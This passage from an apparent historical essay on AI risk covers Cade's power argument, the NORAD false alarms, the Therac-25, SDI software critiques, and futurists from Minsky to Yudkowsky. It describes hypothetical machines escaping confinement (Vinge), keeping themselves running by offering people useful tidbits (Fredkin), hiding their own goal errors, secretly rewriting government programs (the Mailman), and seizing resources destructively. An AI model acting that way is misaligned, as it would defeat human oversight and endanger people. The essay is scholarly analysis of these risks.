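Wiener was mainly concerned with mistakes, but Cade argued in 1966 that states might knowingly give up control to machines to gain power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his argument. Building a machine with superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and a government that had made the effort would want to use the machine for its most important decisions. If the government restricted the machine's information, the advice would be worse, but if it didn't, it would virtually surrender the country to the machine's judgement.

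Cade expected competition to push governments towards surrender. He thought a country led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would rise to dominate the world, so somebody would sooner or later build one. Each of two rival states has a reason to build the machine whatever the other does, because building it would let the state dominate a rival that holds back and avoid defeat by one that builds. Cade thought the process would end in a worldwide dictatorship under a single central authority.

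This resembles Butler's point that people who stop improving their machines will fall behind those who carry on. But Butler's people drift into dependence, while Cade's governments can see what they are giving up. They intend to dominate their rivals, or at least to avoid being dominated, and the machine may serve that purpose exactly as its builders specified, without any bug or badly worded instruction. This isn't quite malicious design either, because the governments don't need to want a machine with a harmful objective.

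The argument depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If machine advice were only somewhat better than human advice, a government could restrict the machine, accept slightly worse decisions and remain independent. Cade asserts that the advantage would be decisive, but gives no evidence in the passage quoted. He also doesn't consider that rival states might agree not to build the machines. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and harder to verify, but governments signed comparable treaties on the testing and spread of nuclear weapons in the same decade.

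## Software errors and failing chips in military and medical computers, 1979–1987

Between 1979 and 1987, computer failures sent American bomber crews running to their aircraft and gave six hospital patients massive overdoses of radiation. The machines were much simpler than those Wiener and Good had imagined, and the causes included a failing chip and a programming error. These failures gave critics of military computing evidence from systems already in use, which Wiener had lacked.

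### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon, Fort Ritchie in Maryland (a reserve post), and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers.

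The apparent attack came from test scenario data that had accidentally entered the live warning computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. Newspapers wrote that an employee had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified documents, describes this as a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow reached the ordinary screens. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

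In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House military aide William Odom (1979) passed on the explanation of the alarm that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The screen showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of the sensor data directly, so they noticed the mismatch within a minute. A conference of officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard.

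Brown found this reassuring on the whole, because people had been able to override the computers' mistakes. But he was defending his own department's system, and other accounts are less reassuring. He wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that bomber crews manned their aircraft and missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. A later National Security Archive posting reports that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. By Brown's account, officers had already dismissed the warning by then.

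Sources disagree about the date of the most famous detail. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at 3 a.m. telling him that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from telephoning the president when another call cancelled the warning. Robert Gates, a former colleague, dates this to November 1979 in his memoirs, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980.

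### A chip that wrote twos, June 1980

NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test site so that simulations would no longer have to run on the live system. The next false alarms came from a hardware fault, which the test site could not prevent. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the number of missiles displayed at each command post.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
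|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none given | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then probably 220 | none given |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

The first of these alarms lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. According to a report by two senators, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), staff at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards a screen showed 220, all supposedly landed already. The alert lasted 33 minutes, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific before it ended.

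Hart and Goldwater report that investigators traced the trouble to a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002, 200 or 220. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn 0 into 2. NORAD's own screen received its information by a different route and never showed the false numbers, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

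This explanation is good but not quite complete. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the official documents, points out that stray twos do not account for the 9,000 or the 6. Brown also told Carter that engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. But false warnings came back on 6 June while NORAD was running the same equipment in the same configuration to look for the error, which suggests that the fault was somewhere in that equipment. Outside engineers also blamed the chip, after ruling out tarnish on its pins.

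The failed chip cost 46 cents, but much of the blame for the false alarm belongs to the message format. If the filler had been an ordinary line test, a stray digit would have produced a garbled test instead of a warning of 200 missiles. NORAD later changed the format. The original was close to the fragile system Yampolskiy describes, in which a single bit separates a friendly machine from a hostile one.

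### People in the loop

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the June data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. The senators wrote that the United States was nowhere near unleashing nuclear war. Staff had often dealt with doubtful signals, since they had held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980.

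GAO was more concerned and said that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. That seems right, because officers who already expect an attack will more readily believe that one has begun.

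The staff's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with their confidence. If everyone knew that the warning of 3 June was false, the Pentagon had little reason to call a higher-level conference, which set off the launch in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous and suggests that people were following their checklists. In the second scare, on 6 June, Strategic Air Command started its engines again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

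On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union had a false alarm of its own. UPI (2019) reports that Soviet satellites indicated the launch of several American missiles, and that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, judged the warnings false. He reportedly reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds looked like missile exhaust. Hart and Goldwater had described this kind of problem in American satellites, which have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch and therefore also pick up natural events, even when every part is working.

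Petrov's reasoning worked because the false attack was small. It would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed hundreds of missiles. American officers had a more reliable check then. They could compare the warning with data from satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty part of the system, whereas in Petrov's case the satellites caused the error.

Soviet engineers also developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike if, for example, it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions. According to the National Security Archive, a few people in a deep bunker would send the final orders. This arrangement leaves very few people in a position to question the system.

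### How radiation flips a bit

A computer can also corrupt its data without any part failing. In the late 1970s, Intel was getting random errors in a memory chip it had introduced in 1974. *Alpha-Particle-Induced Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories* (May and Woods, 1979) traced such errors to the chip packaging.

Chips of this type store each bit as a small electric charge. The packaging contained a few parts per million of uranium and thorium, which decay and give off alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. When an alpha particle passes through the silicon, it knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough of them collect where a bit is stored, they change the charge and the bit flips. Engineers call this a soft error because it does not damage the chip, as Peterson explains in *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*. Writing the correct value again fixes the error.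 NORAD's chip was a different case because it produced false numbers on three separate days, and none of the investigators blamed radiation.

Cleaner packaging solves only part of the problem. Lage, Burnett and colleagues (1993), at Motorola, attributed most soft errors in another type of memory, dense static chips, to cosmic rays. They recommended designing each cell to hold more charge, which makes its stored data harder to corrupt.

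Computers, including those that now run AI systems, can also check for flipped bits. The simplest method adds one bit so that the number of 1s is always even. The data 1011 contain three 1s, so the added bit is 1. If one bit then flips, the count becomes odd and the computer can reject the data, but two flips would leave the count even and go undetected. NORAD added this check and a stronger one to its messages after June 1980. Such a check helps only if the computer calculates the added bit before the data go wrong.

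### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, counts 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six people massive overdoses, and some of those people died. The paper calls the overdoses the most serious computer-related accidents up to that time, at least among nonmilitary accidents that anyone had admitted.

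The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It delivered electrons by spreading a weak beam with magnets, and made X-rays by firing a far more intense electron beam at a metal target. The intense beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place.

The best-known bug was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, one part of the program would act on the correction and another would not. The screen showed the right prescription, but the patient received a beam of X-ray strength with no target in front of it. The bug was easy to miss in testing because a slow typist would never have triggered it.

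An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this kind of accident. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Yet the first safety analysis did not cover the software, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*. When patients were hurt, investigators examined only the hardware because they assumed it was at fault.

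In September 1985, after an overdose elsewhere, the manufacturer modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. That December, a woman treated there developed striped reddening on her hip, and her treatment continued. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until later accidents were understood. An officer could check a suspicious missile warning against radar, but the hospital had no comparable second source for checking what the beam had done.

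Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors played a part. They say most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and unhandled conditions. If so, the typical accident is closer to Wiener's problem of a badly stated purpose than to a bug. Even with the Therac-25, correcting the code would not have restored the interlocks, which the manufacturer had deliberately removed.

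### Could anyone trust a missile defence?

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. David Parnas, a software engineer who had helped to write programs for navy aircraft, joined a panel on the computing it would need, then resigned in 1985. He objected to the software, but told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

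*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting programs with most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, so a few tests cover many cases. But a program that works for the inputs 10 and 20 may fail for 15. If its behaviour depends on just 50 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which would take roughly 36 years to test at a million per second.

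People come to trust large programs by using them and correcting the errors that turn up. A missile defence could not be tested and corrected this way. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to try it out, and the enemy would choose weapons and decoys that the programmers had never seen. A real attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Wiener had raised a similar difficulty about training a machine for nuclear war. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the software. This is a weaker claim than saying it would fail, but it is still a serious objection to a system that has to work the first time.

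John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. In his draft *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He may be right, but a perfectly verified program could still fail if its specification described a different attack from the one that came.

The panel that Parnas had left gave a better reply, proposing to divide the defence into loosely coordinated parts so that engineers could test them separately and one failure would not disable the rest. This would make the problem smaller, but parts with the same design can share the same error, and engineers still could not fully test the parts together before a war.

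In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) writes about weapons that already existed. He accepts that warning systems need computers because people have too little time to analyse the data unaided. But computers can fail because of incomplete specifications, faulty hardware, coding errors or operator mistakes, and more careful programming addresses only some of these. In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD was still reporting false events despite its repairs.

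The danger of a false alarm depends on how a country responds to warnings. A country that launches its missiles on warning may start a war by mistake. Waiting for the first explosions before retaliating avoids this, but the country may then lose many of its missiles in a real attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, thinks that American planning moved toward launching on warning in the late 1970s and weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack first.

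Neither the chip at NORAD nor the bug in the Therac-25 gave a machine a new goal. The chip would have corrupted a weather report in the same way, and the twos it produced were dangerous only because bomber crews were waiting to respond to them. The missile defence might have been different, because its software would have had to rank targets and choose which ones to shoot, with almost no time for anyone to intervene. A reversed sign in that ranking could have made the software target the decoys and let the warheads through, as competently as the hospital planner picks plan C.

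## Futurist writers on careless and hostile design, 1976–2005

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), American officials discover that somebody called the Mailman has been secretly rewriting the programs that run much of the government. They notice only because a few departments still keep their main records on paper. About 30% of the programs they can check against paper show tampering, and they have no direct way to check the rest. The Mailman is a security program from a cancelled government project, and someone left a copy running by mistake, but the officials assume it is a person with an ideology.

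Between 1976 and 2005, scientists and writers who took the danger from advanced machines seriously disagreed about its source. Some feared careless design, others were more afraid of the people who would build or own the machines, and several expected machines to displace humanity even if they worked as intended.

### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky, who had led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword for the 1984 printing of Vinge's novella. He predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He thought this would be very useful but bring three serious risks.

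One is self-deception. People often tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. Minsky thinks this is usually false, because minds do not contain pure, unmixed wishes. Suppose the director of the hospital with the planning program says on Monday that a death should count as much as 50 cures, and on Friday, after complaints about waiting lists, that it should count as much as 10. With a weight of 50, the planner picks plan A, which kills nobody. With a weight of 10, it picks plan B, which scores 130 against A's 100 but kills 5 patients. The director meant what he said on both days, so he had no single real wish that a program could discover by listening more carefully. This is a harder problem than Wiener's, because Wiener assumed that people had a purpose they really desired when he told them to make sure the machine had the same one.

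Minsky also warns against leaving the choice of means to a servant, whether human or machine. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more ways things can go wrong, and people may find out too late that it misinterpreted their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". His examples are Faust and two of Wiener's favourites, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. The mention of malice blurs the point a little, because a clearer order would help a servant who had misunderstood but not one who misinterpreted it on purpose.

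Minsky says the ultimate risk comes from programs designed to keep making themselves more powerful. He expects people to build them out of greed and laziness, since working out what you want is hard. He suggests that someone given three wishes might use the first to ask the genie what they want most. Once machines are that powerful, he argues, the "slightest accident of careless design" would make them put their own goals before people's.

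Minsky does not say whether this accident would be a bug, a specification error or something else, but he gives four examples from fiction. Williamson's humanoids protect people from themselves. The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* protects them from an enemy they had not suspected. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, considers the crew inadequate to their own mission, and the Mailman has motives of its own. Minsky's descriptions involve no mistyped code or failed parts. The first two machines are fairly clear cases of specification error because they have a benevolent purpose that nobody thought through, but the Mailman is harder to classify.

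Minsky offers no argument for the word "slightest", and the hospital planner made the same choice after six of the seven possible single-bit flips. But he is talking about programs that alter themselves, in which small errors could build up. If the planner cut the weight on deaths by 10% every time it revised itself, the weight would fall from 50 to about 15.7 after 11 revisions, and the planner would switch to plan B, though no single revision would look alarming. If Bostrom is right that intelligent agents have reason to protect their final goals, the danger is greatest when the program is clever enough to rewrite itself but not yet clever enough to protect its goals, or when the goals it protects were wrong from the start.

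All three versions of the afterword include the phrase about careless design, but their wording differs elsewhere. The web text, Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), is dated 1 October 1984 but includes a note that he revised it considerably. This version puts the choice of means before self-deception, adds the sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", and softens the claim about machines' goals with "as it were". A third version, Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), has the same date and the new order, but not the added sentence.

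### Advice and operational power

Minsky had already discussed HAL in a paper on the future of AI, and the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory has a commentary on that paper dated 26 September 1976. John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory and later argued with Parnas about missile defence, almost certainly wrote it, because the file is in a directory with the initials JMC. The file is called MINSKY, but Minsky can't have written it, because the writer disagrees with him at length and ends with a letter to "Dear Marvin".

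McCarthy thought that the need to tell a story had distorted science-fiction writers' ideas about robots, because a story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents in which one person's effort is decisive. Bostrom made a similar complaint 26 years later. On HAL, McCarthy advised distinguishing between programs that only give advice and programs with operational powers. He thought people should not give operational powers to a program they understand poorly if its actions could cause a disaster. He also saw a big difference between using a program's advice as a source of ideas and following it trustingly.

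This would have saved HAL's crew, since a machine that only gives advice cannot turn off anyone's life support. It would do less for the operators in Good's story, whose machine stays switched on simply by recommending the right staff. That works only if people trust the machine's advice, so the second half of McCarthy's advice matters at least as much as the first. It is also harder to enforce, because an engineer can leave out the wire between a computer and an airlock but cannot make a committee sceptical.

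McCarthy wanted machines to be obedient and to give the user a full picture of the consequences of every course of action they were considering. He thought this was attainable, but the full picture could be very long. If a program considers 1,000 plans with 10 notable consequences each, a user who spends 10 seconds on each consequence will need about 28 hours to read them all. Minsky's lazy master would not read even a summary. Most users would ask for one, and the program would then decide what to leave out.

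McCarthy also thought that designers should not copy human motives. A person may start pursuing something because it resembles a thing that once brought food or approval, then keep pursuing it for its own sake, even when it conflicts with what first made it attractive. He considered it difficult and inappropriate to build programs that behave this way. He claimed that the dangers of intelligent machines would differ from those in stories, not that the machines would be safe.

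*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes a conference at Lake Como in June 1972, where McCarthy and nine others met to consider threats to humanity from machines with humanlike intelligence. They worried, for example, that political megalomaniacs might use such machines. The organiser, Donald Michie, circulated Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine, though not Wiener's article. The group claimed it was too early to act and favoured waiting until the machines were more capable. Powell calls this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding.

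Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, told Pamela McCorduck for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979) that his colleagues also wanted him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligences were coming. He thought this would be too late, because once machines started getting smart, they might cover in hours what had taken human society tens of thousands of years.

### Hostile builders and reckless ones

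Fredkin expected that machines would eventually have independent goals "no matter what we do", since it is very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than you as a slave. He was equally worried about who would build the first one. He said that he could buy a machine for $5 that was better than one that had cost $5 million twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved roughly every year. If prices kept falling at that rate, a paper boy could one day save up for the necessary hardware in a month, and a "mad genius" could develop AI in private by relying on what others had done. Fredkin thought that governments couldn't license computers and might need another artificial intelligence to find out what the genius was doing.

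Fredkin used this to criticise McCarthy's proposal to ask an artificial intelligence what to do about artificial intelligence. The plan assumes that the good guys have one first. He also did not think that anyone could rely on pulling the plug, because the machine could toss people "a few tidbits", such as the cure for a disease, and they would keep it running whatever its real motives were. He concluded that people should go ahead with the research, but in a way that promised to be best for all of society. He gave little detail about what that would involve.

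*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler, is mainly about nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule, but it also predicts machines with superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, recalls Drexler's remark that, given what nanotechnology can do, governments might simply decide that they no longer need citizens. A ruler usually needs people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines met these needs, he could neglect or kill his subjects and lose little. The harm in this scenario comes from the deliberate misuse of obedient machines, so making them more obedient would only make it worse.

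Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was more afraid of individuals. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000, he argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines differ from nuclear weapons in two important ways. They could copy themselves, so a single release might spread without limit. And building them would require mostly knowledge, rather than the rare materials or large factories needed for a bomb. A small group could then do damage on a scale that had once taken a state. Joy also took seriously the prospect that robots would replace people, but much of the article's urgency came from his fear that people would misuse knowledge.

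Joy and Fredkin both worried about the lone builder but reached opposite conclusions. Fredkin thought trying to stop research was hopeless because someone somewhere would carry on. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, with inspections to check that they had. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. This example only partly supports his case, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972 and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme anyway.

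Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of electronic circuits, expected people to go to war over godlike machines before any machine had harmed anyone. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build such machines, and Terrans, who think the risk of extinction is too great. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterwards they would have no chance. De Garis thought the war could kill billions if it was fought with late twenty-first-century weapons. He counted himself a Cosmist, though a troubled one. *Erewhon* also contains a war between people over machines that have not yet harmed anyone, on a smaller scale.

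### Confinement and competition

Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote fiction, asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could plan for ten years while about five minutes passed for the masters, who might not have finished reading his first message. Vinge concluded that the prisoner would eventually find a way out. He added that a human mind running fast was only the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. A stronger kind would differ from us as we differ from dogs, and running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would not produce human insight.

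Vinge's thought experiment is persuasive about the prisoner's opportunities to escape, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to. A person locked in a house would, but a machine might not unless escaping helped with whatever it was trying to do, a possibility Vinge does not discuss.

He also argued against building rules like Asimov's into the machine. Any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He thought the same pressure would defeat a ban. Even if every government were terrified of superhuman machines, each step towards them would bring such great economic and military advantages that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else took it first. This extends Cade's argument about rival states to companies and even artists.

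Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would break down there. He included Good's intelligence explosion in it, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening. These outcomes don't require an error or an enemy. Accident plays a part only at the start, when researchers who are "just tweaking some parameters" may be surprised by what they have made.

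Vinge thought people could not steer the rise of superhuman intelligence once it began, but he hoped they could influence it by choosing how it started. He suggested putting more effort into connecting people with computers, so that people themselves would become the superhuman intelligences. He had hoped to show that this was safer, but admitted that he couldn't. He reasoned that millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, while a machine designed from scratch might be much gentler. Most of the other writers in this section assume that the machine would be more dangerous.

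Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and hardware might stop improving long before it caught up.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that people dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines may well become more intelligent than people fairly soon, and that machines will then dominate instead. Warwick later had a silicon chip implanted in his arm and came to recommend that people keep up with machines by linking their bodies to computers.

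The philosopher John Leslie paid more attention to ordinary breakdowns. In *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of ways humanity might become extinct, he listed a nuclear war started by computers and the failure of a computer network on which everyone's survival had come to depend. The NORAD alarms had made the first easy to imagine, and Butler had described the second when he estimated how long people would last without machines. A random fault would be enough to cause either. Leslie also considered the possibility that computers might replace people.

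### Replacement as the intended result

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to treating the replacement of people by machines as the plan. In a passage of *Mind Children* (1988) quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he agrees that intelligent machines threaten our existence, because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He argues that we still have very little choice but to build them quickly, because sooner or later we will face a deadly virus, an asteroid or an expanding sun. In his view, a larger and more capable culture can deal with larger dangers, which happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

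The mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a 10% chance of destruction every century, it has about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting for ever. If growth halves the risk each century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. But the calculation leaves out the risk from the machines themselves. Rushing makes sense only if the natural dangers are greater than that risk, and one of those dangers, the expansion of the sun, is billions of years away.

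Moravec writes about "a culture", and he regarded robots as humanity's children, so he could count a world where only machines survived as a success. Good had been less sure when he imagined, in a 1970 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes, machines carrying on a complex society after people had died out. He wrote that if machines cannot be conscious, such a society would be pointless, because no one would be there to be interested. He gave it a value of zero, but still preferred it to societies in which most people had lived in misery, which he thought had negative value.

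In *Robot* (1999), Moravec suggested laws to make robot-run industries treat people well, and taxes on those industries to support everyone in retirement. But he also observed that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, so it is not obvious why the robot-run industries would keep paying the taxes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more cheerful. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), an imaginary reader asks him whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the chance to expand our minds, and he answers, "Yeah, basically." In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he accepted that no purely technical safeguard would work, since a greater intelligence could always get round the measures of a lesser one. He expected people to merge with their machines, and thought the best protection was to encourage tolerance and respect for knowledge in society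 now, so that the intelligence that grew out of it would share those values. This could work if machines take on their makers' values, as children sometimes do. But if Minsky was right about accidents of careless design, a tolerant society could still build a machine that lacked its values.

The table gives the cause that each writer stressed most, although several of them mentioned others.

| Author | Year | Main cause of harm | Remedy |
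|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1976 | Trusting a poorly understood program | Limit it to advice |
| Fredkin | 1979 | Independent goals, or a reckless builder | Develop AI for all of society |
| Minsky | 1984 | Careless design | Understand how the machine will carry out a wish |
| Drexler | 1986 | Misuse by governments | Confine machines and inspect results |
| Moravec | 1988, 1999 | Competition | Laws and taxes for robot industries |
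| Vinge | 1993 | Competition | Better starting conditions |
| Leslie | 1996 | Breakdown or accidental war | Take extinction risks seriously |
| Warwick | 1997 | Superior intelligence | Link people to computers |
| Kurzweil | 1999, 2005 | Machines with alien values | Merge with them, spread good values |
| Joy | 2000 | Misuse by individuals | Give up dangerous research |
| De Garis | 2005 | War over whether to build | Start the debate early |

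### Warwick, Joy and their critics

Warwick's critics often objected to him more than to his argument. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas lectures in 2000, the computer scientist Simon Colton complained that he was no spokesman for artificial intelligence and that giving him such influence would damage the public's view of science. After the lectures, an audience member replied that they had been balanced and not at all sensationalist, but neither comment helps settle whether machines will dominate the earth.

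Warwick's argument is incomplete because people do not dominate the earth by intelligence alone. They also want things, such as land and food, that other animals were using. A machine far more intelligent than any person, but with no use for anything people need, would not obviously push them aside. Warwick would need a reason to expect machines to compete with us, such as a purpose that required resources, or builders who were competing with each other.

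John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid answered Joy in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists" (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for looking at where the technology was heading and ignoring the society around it. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until the public turned against it and companies had to retreat. They thought intelligent robots were much further off than Joy supposed, so people would have plenty of time to respond in similar ways.

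Joy's article had already partly answered this, because he was calling for people to give up research, which is itself a social response. Kurzweil criticized him on different grounds. He accepted that people should give up specific technologies, such as molecular machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but argued that abandoning whole fields would deprive people of cures, require something like a totalitarian government and drive the work underground.

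Brown and Duguid's example fits some of these dangers much better than others. Public opposition can ruin a company trying to sell a new crop, and it could probably slow down one trying to sell robots. But Fredkin's mad genius has no customers, so public opposition would have little effect.

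## Programming mistakes in a superintelligence, 2001–2015

Minsky warned about careless design in 1984, but he said little about which mistakes would matter or how a machine might recover from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) tried to answer both questions in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for a machine that would benefit people and not harm them. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought such a machine might quickly become a superintelligence, far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, so he ruled out safeguards that would work only while it was weak or misinformed.

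By 2014 several writers were arguing that a mistake in a superintelligence's final goal could destroy humanity even if its makers meant well. Their critics thought this made no sense, because a machine clever enough to do so much damage would surely notice the mistake.

### Checking a plan before acting

Yudkowsky starts from a simple rule for choosing actions. The machine scores each possible outcome by how far it fulfils each final goal and how much that goal matters. It then weights the scores by the probability of each outcome and takes the action with the highest total. The hospital planner follows a basic version of this rule, without the probabilities. The rule doesn't include subgoals. A real machine needs them as shortcuts because it can't calculate every consequence of every action, but these shortcuts can cause mistakes.

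His example is dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window. To avoid hurting anyone, the machine has to know that heavy objects fall and injure people, and have enough computing power to work out what will happen. It also has to realise that this action needs more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. If it treats the drop as trivial, it won't apply its good intentions or its knowledge of gravity.

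Yudkowsky proposes detecting mistakes in layers. The machine uses quick rules of thumb to form a plan and looks for problems along the way. Before acting, it checks whether the finished plan could have large or irreversible effects. If so, it looks much further ahead for harm. Checking one finished plan takes far less computing than checking every alternative. He admits that this isn't foolproof, since a danger that the machine ignored while planning is harder to deal with afterwards.

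A machine could also do harm through many changes that are each too small for a safety check to catch. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that accidentally clears one bit throughout its memory by making a million decisions, each affecting a block of 64 kilobytes. A check for changes to more than a gigabyte would miss every one, although together they cover about 64 gigabytes. He expected engineers to solve this problem long before a machine could hurt anyone. The poisoner in *The Naked Sun* deliberately exploits a similar weakness by dividing a murder into tasks that look innocent.

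He calls a mistake "non-malicious" if the machine's final goals are fine but it fails to achieve them, for instance because it has its facts wrong. He considers such mistakes among the least frightening, since the machine has reasons to correct them and will make fewer as it becomes more intelligent. He also expects plenty of warning. He estimates that programmers would see several dozen crashes before a mistake that made the machine stop wanting to help people, and several dozen obvious failures of that sort before one that nobody noticed. If "several dozen" means 36 in both cases, about 1,300 crashes would come before the first unnoticed failure.

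These ratios are guesses, and they are reassuring only if the obvious failures happen while the machine is still weak. Yudkowsky describes how an early failure could instead go unnoticed. A young machine that can rewrite itself accidentally wipes out its goals, and it is not yet able to find the error but is already clever enough to hide it.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Yudkowsky says people often asked him about what he calls a "subgoal stomp", in which a machine pursues a subgoal so hard that it defeats its main goal. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process.

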